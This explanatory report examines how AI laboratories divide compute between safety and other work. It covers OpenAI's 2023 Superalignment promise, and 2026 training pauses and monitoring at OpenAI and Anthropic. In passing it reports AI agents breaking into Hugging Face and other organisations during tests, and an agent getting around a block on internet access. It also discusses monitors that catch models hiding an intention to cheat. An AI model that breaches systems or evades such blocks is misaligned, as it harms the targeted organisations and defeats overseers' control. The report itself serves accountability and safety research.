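A team that has won an allocation can still lose it. Dai said that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Training runs have grown since then. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in September 2026, Brockman said OpenAI had trained its new model Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the company's first run of that size.

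Pressure from rivals can also take compute away from research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's model on independent tests. The Financial Times described a wider shift of resources from experimental work to ChatGPT's language models, but did not say how much compute moved because of the code red. A Google engineer said in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) that the company usually responds to serious underperformance with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Research can therefore lose chips when a product succeeds and customers use more compute, or when it falls behind and the company wants to catch up.

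### How a shortage reaches a team

When executives refuse a request for compute, the team at least knows it can't run the experiment and can look for a question that needs less. A grant that is too small can be almost as bad. Suppose a team wants to test whether a new training method still works as models grow, using models with 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If the amount of training data grows in proportion to the model, the compute needed for a run rises with the square of the model's size. The three runs then need 1, 16 and 256 units of compute. The team has to do each run with and without the method, so it asks for 546 units.

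If the managers grant half of that, 273 units, the team can do both small runs and both medium runs for 34 units. The remaining 239 are not enough for one large run. The team could use them to repeat the smaller comparisons seven more times, which would make those results more reliable, but it still wouldn't know whether the method works at the size that matters to the company. The managers could then reasonably say that the idea remains unproven and refuse the next request.

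Delays and interruptions waste compute as well as time. A training job saves its progress at intervals, and when another team takes its chips, the job loses the work done since the last save. If it saves every six hours, an interruption erases three hours of work on average, so one interruption a day wastes about an eighth of the chip time, not counting the wait for new chips. A pause of several months can make an experiment pointless, because the model being studied may be out of date by the time the team gets chips again.

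A team may also get older chips that the main projects no longer want. These are slower and often have less memory, so a large model has to be spread over more of them. The team may also have no access to the newest model, either because running it for staff would take capacity from customers or because the company restricts access for security, which more chips would not change. A safety team without access has to test its methods on an older model and hope that the results carry over. The staff quoted in the Financial Times and Bloomberg reports mention neither problem, so it is unclear how common they are.

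Shortages also change which questions researchers choose. Dai said that people at Google who want more compute often pick short-term problems whose results could go into the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, said that some researchers at top laboratories work on language models even though they are more interested in other subjects. Those who join the big training run can expect compute and promotion, he said, and those who don't "won't have any accelerators", meaning AI chips. A team that has changed its subject to get compute may have plenty of it, and so would not show up in a survey of teams that are short of compute.

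### Whether safety teams fare worse

The complaints at OpenAI divide mainly along the line between language-model research and other work. Before the company dropped Sora, the Sora team felt under-resourced even though Sora was a released product. OpenAI also refused requests for compute from its Superalignment team, despite its 2023 promise, but that alone does not show that managers treated safety worse than other long-term research.

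Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy at OpenAI and left for Anthropic, did the work closest to safety of anyone in the Financial Times report. Two people said that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. It is unclear from the report whether she lacked compute. The economist Tom Cunningham also left, but he objected that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

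Most safety research is on language models, which gives it one advantage over video generation in competing for compute. Chen places alignment in the same area as post-training, close to the company's main work. An alignment team that can improve how the next model behaves has a good argument for compute. A team studying problems that may arise only with much more capable models is in a position more like Tworek's, asking for chips now for results that the current product does not need. Such a team probably fares worse, though this may be more because its work is far from the next release than because it is about safety.

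Some safety researchers also find it harder to take their work elsewhere. Dai, Antonoglou and Goldie could leave, raise money and rent chips, and Goldie said that her company had obtained about as much compute as Google had offered her to stay. McGrath's company shows that interpretability research is possible outside the laboratories, but someone who wants to examine an unreleased model can't take the model along. A laboratory has less reason to offer extra compute to a researcher who can't easily move the project.

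Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" at OpenAI. He gave no figure and did not say what he was counting, and he was promoting a new model at the time. A better test would take requests of similar size from safety teams and other long-term research teams, and compare how many the managers granted, how long the teams waited and how often they lost chips partway through. Laboratories that hold regular allocation rounds should have most of these records, but none has published such a comparison.

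## OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent for superintelligence safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling future AI systems. The team it founded for this work lasted ten months and, according to people who worked on it or with it, received a small fraction of that amount. The main events are on the public record, but the figures for how much compute the team received come from anonymous staff. OpenAI worded the promise so loosely that its executives and critics can still disagree about whether the company broke it.

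### The announcement and the research plan

OpenAI named the new team Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could control a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than they are. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. They made the promise twice in their announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). At the top, they introduced the team and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, they dedicated the same 20 percent, "over the next four years", to solving superintelligence alignment. They called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" there, but said they expected many teams to contribute.

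The words "to date" limited the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding any it obtained later. This limit was easy to miss in some accounts of the promise. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include future purchases. In a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike left out "to date", writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

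The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute to align more capable systems. It first needed a way to train models on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. One approach was to have other AI systems help judge them, for example by pointing out errors in a long program. Another was to study how a model trained on questions that people can check behaves on questions they can't. The team would then test the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and for problems in its internal workings. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its methods caught them.

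All of this takes compute, since the team would have to train and run large models many times. It would need the most at the end, when it could run many copies of an automated researcher. A budget that started small and grew could therefore have suited the plan, if the team had enough chips early on to build an automated researcher worth running.

OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. Its executives did not keep to this distinction when they later said what the 20 percent was for.

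### The resignations and the end of the team

The team lost one of its leaders after four months. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned later that month, and Sutskever gave up his board seat. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was then discussing how Sutskever could continue his work there. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) wrote that people who knew the team said Sutskever never came back to work and no longer directed it, although some reports said he was leading it remotely.

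Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike published his reasons for resigning three days later. Leike had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". By then OpenAI was dissolving the team. It told the roughly 25 remaining members that it would move them to other groups.

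Leike's statement is the strongest evidence of a shortage, because he led the team and made the statement under his own name. But he gave no figures, and a team can struggle for compute even when it has received everything it was promised. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* later reported that Leike had accused OpenAI of not keeping its commitment, which is a stronger claim than he makes in the posts Kahn quotes.

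Sutskever's departure is weaker evidence about compute. When he left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was safe and beneficial. He testified in October 2025 that he had left because he had "a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. By then he had founded another company, Safe Superintelligence.

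### What the team received, according to people who knew it

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn published the accounts of about six people familiar with the team. They all said that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023. The team received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which the leadership reassessed every quarter. OpenAI's researchers could also request "flex" compute for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals. The sources said that other executives, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

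Other teams at OpenAI have also complained that their requests for compute were refused. But if the company had set aside a fifth of its July 2023 compute for the superintelligence safety team, as it had promised, the team could have used that before asking for more. Kahn's sources described no such reserve and said the team competed for its compute budget each quarter like any other.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said that it grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, and that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. This fits Leike's remark about the preceding months and Mark Chen's account of the reasoning models, which survived early resistance partly because Sutskever believed in them. One source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, Sutskever's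 quarrel with Altman cannot be the main cause, since OpenAI was already withholding compute while he was still in favour.

A more precise figure appeared in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it actually had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The newsletter thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, and on staff memos, some of which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes.

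If the four were counting chips, the team's share of processing power was even lower. They could also be wrong about the total, since a member of the team would know its budget but might not know how many chips the whole company had. Even if OpenAI had only half as much compute as they thought, the team's share would have been 2 to 4 percent, far below the promised 20.

According to the same passage, the researchers believed that the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this explanation for the poor chips, but the denial that thezvi quotes does not address the figure of 1 to 2 percent. The New Yorker also reported that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said so, an executive involved in the decisions thought that OpenAI could not keep its promise. But the quoted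 passage gives no source for the conversation, and there is no published record of it.

The two investigations support each other, but their sources should not be counted as ten separate witnesses, because the team had only about 25 members when it ended and some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. Former members may also have resented how the company treated them. But they had good reasons to stay anonymous. Kahn reports that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticise it, or the company could take back their vested shares. Altman said he had not known about this term, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its exit papers.

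OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. It could settle the matter by publishing the team's quarterly budgets alongside its total compute for July 2023, but has not. The shortage is well supported, by Leike under his own name and by several people who agree with him, but the figure of 1 to 2 percent comes only from anonymous sources.

### How much compute the promise covered

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or a total spread over the period at 5 percent a year. The team might also have received 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth.

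Under any of these readings, the promise was tied to OpenAI's compute in 2023, so it became a smaller share of the company's compute as that compute grew. If a laboratory promises a share *s* of its current compute, which then grows by a factor *g* each year, the promised amount is *s*/*g*ⁿ of its compute after *n* years. At fourfold annual growth, a 20 percent share falls to 5 percent after one year, 1.25 percent after two and less than 0.1 percent after four.

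Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, a fifth of which is 20,600. The table compares that fixed amount with a fifth of OpenAI's total at each later date.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute, in H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1,743,000 |
| 20,600 as a share of it | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| A fifth of it | 20,600 | 77,200 | 348,600 |

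If the promise meant a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, it called for an estimated 17 times as much by the end of 2025 as it did if it meant a fifth of the 2023 stock. Across Epoch AI's range of estimates for the 2025 stock, the fixed 2023 amount is between 0.9 and 1.6 percent of the total. OpenAI has committed to spending about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. If its stock also only triples, the same 20,600 will be about 0.4 percent of it by the end of 2026.

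OpenAI made its promise in July, when it probably had fewer chips than at the end of the year. If its compute also quadrupled during 2023, it had about half of the year-end stock in July. But OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips and can sign contracts for them long before they arrive, so the compute it had "secured" could have included chips that cloud companies were due to deliver in 2024. The next table uses the stock at the end of 2024 as a generous guess at what OpenAI had secured.

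| What "secured to date" might cover | Total | 20% in every year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use in July 2023 | about 52,000 | about 10,000 | about 2,600 |
| Chips in use by the end of 2023 | 103,000 | 20,600 | 5,150 |
| Chips in use by the end of 2024 | 386,000 | 77,200 | 19,300 |

The largest result is 30 times the smallest. Choosing a date, a unit and a minimum for each year would have removed nearly all of this spread.

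Converting the promise into money narrows the range a little. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 20,600 H100-equivalents for four years would cost about $1.4 billion, while renting 5,150 would cost about $360 million. The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, described the promised compute as potentially worth more than a billion dollars. That figure fits 20 percent in every year much better than 5 percent, but it is the magazine's valuation, and OpenAI may never have made one.

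The team is said to have received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. At the end of 2023, that was about 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents, less than any amount in the table. If OpenAI's stock then grew steadily, it had reached about 180,000 by mid-May 2024. Two percent of that was 3,600, which is more than the smallest amount in the table but less than all the others.

The team's 1 to 2 percent was less than OpenAI had promised. While the team existed, from July 2023 to May 2024, a fifth of the 2023 stock was more than a tenth of the company's compute, even after allowing for growth. The team's share is close to the 1.2 percent for the end of 2025, but the team no longer existed by then.

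If the promise is read as leaving most of the compute to the fourth year, it requires almost nothing in the first three, so OpenAI had not broken it when it dissolved the team and has until July 2027 to deliver the rest. If OpenAI gave 1 percent of its 2023 stock in each of the first three years and 17 percent in the last, the 17 percent would be 17,500 H100-equivalents, about 1 percent of what it had at the end of 2025. A company growing this fast has a strong reason to wait, because chips that make up a fifth of its capacity in the first year are a very small share by the fourth. But the delay means researchers get the compute when newer models need much more of it for the same kind of experiment.

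### OpenAI's account of the promise

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in May 2024, thanking him and writing that the company needed to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this as a shift from theoretical work on making future models safe towards testing models under development. That shift could have left Leike's team short of compute even if safety work as a whole was growing.

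Two months later, five United States senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the actual percentage was. They had already left out the words "secured to date", which limited the promise to computing resources OpenAI had secured when it made it.

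Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered at the end of July that the company was upholding its commitment, according to NDTV (2024). He said it covered at least 20 percent of the resources OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, over several years. He added that the company had always intended it for safety work in general, not for one team. He did not give the percentage the senators had asked about.

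Altman restated the promise on 1 August, writing that at least a fifth of "the computing resources" would go to "safety efforts across the entire company". He introduced this with "as we said last july", but he dropped the original's limit to compute already secured and its four-year period, and replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "safety efforts".

Critics accused OpenAI of rewriting the promise, because people in and around the company had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. In the 2023 announcement, however, Leike and Sutskever dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and wrote that they expected many teams to work on it. OpenAI could therefore have given some of the 20 percent to other groups studying the problem without breaking the promise. Counting all safety work toward the 20 percent is harder to defend, because the announcement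 explicitly treated the safety of current products as additional. Even if other teams were entitled to a share, OpenAI had called the Superalignment team its main bet on the problem and then refused the team's requests for compute.

The wider definition could make the promise very easy to keep. Suppose OpenAI used half of its compute at the end of 2025 to serve customers, with a monitoring overhead of 4 percent. Monitoring alone would have used about 35,000 H100-equivalents, well over the 20,600 in a fifth of the 2023 stock. OpenAI could then have met Kwon's version of the promise with routine monitoring and no alignment research. The compute it moved to safety in 2026 could also count.

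If Altman meant a fifth of all the compute OpenAI has at any time, his version would be far more demanding and would have required nearly 350,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI has not said which meaning it accepts, and it has not published the figures needed to check either one. In its letter to the senators, OpenAI also said it was keeping the commitment, which is hard to reconcile with Murati's reported view that it had never been realistic. Both could be true only if the company was by then counting much work outside the Superalignment team.

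According to The Decoder, Altman gave the New Yorker a more general explanation in 2026. He said that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. He explained his changing commitments by saying that some people want a leader who is sure of a view and sticks to it, but that the field changes extremely quickly. He may have come to think that the Superalignment plan was a poor use of scarce chips, which would be a reason to announce a smaller commitment but would not show that OpenAI kept its original one.

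### Testimony in the Musk lawsuit

The team came up again in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, another co-founder, argued that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission. The trial allowed former staff to testify, but the judge warned the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports.

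Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve both her team and the Superalignment team. But according to reports from May 2024, OpenAI had already told the Superalignment staff that they would move to other groups. The May date is more reliable because those reports appeared within days of the event.

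On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI gets through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products need it, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Superalignment plan assumed that alignment research, at least, did need it. OpenAI can fairly argue that its commercial deals brought in compute that safety researchers could also use, but the 2023 wording didn't entitle them to any additional compute from deals made after July 2023.

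Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. This was his opinion of the purpose of a team he had helped lead, and it does not show how many chips the team had. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports. The case was about Musk's claims and OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the company kept its promise on compute.

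### The research that the team did not do

With the compute it had, the team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people who will one day have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but did not describe them. Neither OpenAI nor the team's former members have published a list of the projects that OpenAI refused or the team gave up.

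The 2023 plan suggests that a lack of compute would have most hurt repeating tests of AI-assisted judging on the largest models and training a series of misaligned models to test detection methods. Both need far more compute than a small team's first tests of AI-assisted judging on modest models. This is an inference from the plan, and the team might have changed its priorities anyway. OpenAI had warned at the start that the goal was "incredibly ambitious" and that it might fail, so the lost compute might also have gone into experiments that produced nothing useful.

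The effect of the missing chips is also hard to separate from the effect of staff departures. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Some former Superalignment members may have continued working on the same questions in other groups or at other companies, so the field may have kept work that OpenAI lost. If OpenAI delivers the rest of the 20 percent before July 2027, much of it will go to researchers who had no part in the original plan.

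## The shift of compute towards safety in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during a test. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Over the next few months both companies delayed training, moved engineers and, by their own accounts, put more resources into safety. A laboratory can reassign chips much faster than it can buy them, since its managers only have to change which jobs the chips run. OpenAI announced its first pause four weeks after it disclosed the breach. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' announcements, which give more detail about the work they stopped than about where the compute went.

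### OpenAI's training pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the Hugging Face breach and to tests of the unreleased model Astra on 7 August. After those tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety rules. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

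A pause in training frees chips, but safety researchers benefit only if managers give them the chips. If the paused training had been using 100,000 chips, about as many as OpenAI used to train Astra, two weeks would have freed 33.6 million chip-hours, worth about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI said it used the time to harden its research systems and to attack them as an intruder would, and that it ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. Some of the freed compute therefore went to safety work, but the rest could have gone to serving customers or to capability experiments. Some chips may also have stood idle, because a large experiment takes time to prepare.

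A pause can also interrupt safety research. In late September, after an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Many safety experiments consist of watching a capable model use tools, so a pause this broad would stop them unless OpenAI made exceptions.

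OpenAI later made such delays part of its normal procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company pauses internal training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by the staff, and another before it goes to customers. These reviews strengthen safety testers' position, because managers who want a model released have to find the chips to test it. The reviews do less for researchers whose experiments don't affect the next release.

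### The 20 percent monitoring overhead

OpenAI also introduced a new system to monitor its riskiest work. Constantin reported that it adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not charge customers for this. The overhead is about five times the 4 percent assumed in the earlier examples.

The 20 percent is relative to the compute used by the monitored work, so safety's share of a laboratory's total compute depends on how much of its work is monitored. A laboratory with 100,000 chips that monitored all its work at this rate would use about 83,300 chips for the work and 16,700 for monitoring. If it monitored only 10,000 chips' worth of work, monitoring would take 2,000 chips, or 2 percent of the total.

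By November OpenAI had expanded its monitoring to cover its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use that involves tools. The monitors for ordinary use may use less compute than the August system, so the 20 percent figure may not hold for all of this monitoring.

Laboratory staff now use a large amount of compute by running models in their own work. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 a day. These figures imply an average of at least $940, so a thousand researchers would use at least $940,000 a day. A 20 percent overhead would add at least $188,000.

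Monitoring more agent activity takes more compute, so OpenAI's recorded safety compute would rise if its capability researchers used more agents to develop the next model. The monitoring may well be necessary, since agents with access to a laboratory's systems have already caused harm. It can also give researchers examples of real misbehaviour. But monitoring applies a known method, and researchers looking for a better one can't use the chips it occupies.

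Research could reduce the overhead of monitoring. OpenAI says that effective monitoring depends on how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. A smaller monitor might be enough for the first kind of model, so experiments on keeping models' reasoning readable could eventually save more compute than they use.

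### How much compute OpenAI moved

In September, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10 percent of compute had moved from training new models to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reported, in August, that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

Chen said where the compute came from, but his percentages could be shares of all OpenAI's compute, of its research compute, or only of the compute that trains new models. The table applies his percentages to Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. The last row is based on a guess that final training runs take a quarter of research compute, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that most research compute goes to other work.

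| Possible denominator | Size in H100-equivalents | 5 to 10 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's compute | 1,743,000 | 87,000 to 174,000 |
| Research and development | 900,000 | 45,000 to 90,000 |
| Final training runs | 225,000 | 11,000 to 23,000 |

OpenAI probably had far more compute by September 2026, so the real amounts were probably larger. The first reading is the most natural and would make the transfer at least four times the fixed amount OpenAI promised to superintelligence safety in 2023. On the last reading, the transfer could be only about half the promised amount.

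The transfer may have been temporary. If OpenAI moved the compute back after one month, 5 to 10 percent would average 0.4 to 0.8 percent over a year.

Monitoring could also account for the whole transfer. If monitoring adds a 20 percent overhead, a laboratory with 100,000 chips needs 5,000 of them to monitor work that runs on 25,000, and 10,000 to monitor work that runs on 50,000. OpenAI could therefore move 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety by monitoring between a quarter and half of its work, without giving its alignment researchers any more compute. There is no public evidence that this happened, but Chen's figure can't be read as an increase in safety research until OpenAI publishes what it counted.

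Chen is in charge of research and should know the true number. But he gave his figure while OpenAI was under heavy criticism for the breach, when a large number would have been welcome. The figure is good evidence that OpenAI moved a noticeable amount of compute, but weak evidence of how much safety researchers gained.

### The end of the Preparedness team

OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported this after the Hugging Face breach, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Senior staff in separate teams took over different parts of the work, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the cuts as part of "streamlining" before its share sale. Altman had asked employees to prepare for the sale by dropping "side quests"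 and concentrating on ChatGPT. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, and its ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, had also recently left.

This does not contradict Chen's figure, because the tests can continue on the same chips under different managers. People who sit closer to the teams that build a model may also get access to it sooner, and the new safety reviews give OpenAI a reason to keep testing.

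Dividing the safety work among several groups left it without a single team that could ask for compute on its behalf. OpenAI's leaders reassess projects in regular rounds, and most people who described the Superalignment team's budget thought the team did worse after losing its most influential member. A specialist on biological risk within a larger group must first persuade that group's manager, who has other projects to protect. Safety compute is also harder to count now that the tests are spread across several budgets. Outsiders can't tell from these changes whether testing has more or fewer chips than before.

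### What Anthropic moved

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. Thirteen days later, on 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. (Environments are simulated settings where a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning.) Anthropic also reassigned engineers.

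Besides the incidents, the two companies faced pressure from an open letter. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed it, asking the United States government to help build a way of slowing frontier development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The leaders who made the decisions had therefore already said publicly that slowing down might be right, and it is hard to separate the effect of the letter from that of the breaches.

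Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law on frontier AI and described steps the company had taken without one. It had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. If no incident prompted it, a company can free compute for safety without a new emergency, though this delay followed months of public incidents and Amodei's call for a slower pace in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

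Anthropic has not disclosed how many chips the pre-training run needs, but if it needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, a six-week delay would free about 100 million chip-hours. Giving all of that to safety research would roughly triple the compute available for it during those six weeks, from the 52,000 H100-equivalents estimated earlier to about 152,000.

Anthropic has not promised to do this. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company's smaller-scale research and development continues during the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in his notes to the essay that this work would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. If researchers run these smaller experiments on the chips meant for pre-training, capability research loses less than six weeks and safety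 research gains little.

Amodei gave more detail about staff, saying that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. These employees know how to run large jobs on thousands of chips, and safety teams may be short of that skill as well as of compute.

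The number of people moved is a poor guide to the amount of compute moved, because how much they will use depends on what they do. An engineer who trains a series of models to test an alignment method may need thousands of chips, while one who repairs a security flaw may need hardly any. Much of the work that Amodei described is security. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. That work uses some inference, but little compared with a training run.

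Anthropic has also built highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, to make the models harder to steal. Chips in these clusters are probably harder to lend to other teams, so Anthropic's "single, fungible pool" may become less fungible. A safety team that wants to study the newest model would have to work inside the restricted cluster and compete for its chips with the team training there.

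### The 14-day wait

Under one of the November measures, when Anthropic trains a model better than its previous best, it waits 14 days before using the model in research on future models. Security and alignment work is exempt, so researchers in those areas can use the model as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use. Business Today describes the wait as an experiment.

Amodei intends the rule to keep people in control of a process in which each model helps build the next. The rule also affects the division of compute. During the 14 days at Anthropic, capability researchers cannot use the new model to develop its successors, so safety researchers face less competition for the chips that run it. If the company produced such a model every three months, the wait would cover about 15 percent of the year. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which at the same rate would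 cover between two thirds and nearly all of the year.

The benefit depends on how Anthropic applies the exemption. Alignment work is hard to separate from product work, so a team eager to start could describe much of its research as alignment. The wait also restricts only one use of one model, so capability researchers can keep using the previous model and the rest of the chips, and Anthropic could use the compute saved during the wait to serve customers.

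### What the delays cost

The companies describe the main drawback as lost time. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays" in using models inside the company and bringing them to market. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model for four months.

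Six weeks also meant more lost progress than they would have a year earlier. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of progress on such tasks would have taken about twelve weeks the previous year.

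The loss of revenue may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic has been short of chips. When customers already want more inference than a company can supply, sales of a new model partly replace sales of the old one, and the company can use the chips that would have run the new model to keep selling the old one. It still loses the higher price a better model might have brought, and it may lose customers to a rival with newer models.

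Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei published the essay, less than two weeks after the company was listed. The rise counts against the idea that shareholders would immediately punish a company for slowing down, but it doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, because one day's trading has many possible causes.

### How rivals responded

On 12 September, the four largest laboratories publicly endorsed a slower pace of development within about nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A few days earlier, Pachocki had written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities. None of these statements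 committed a company to move a particular amount of compute to safety.

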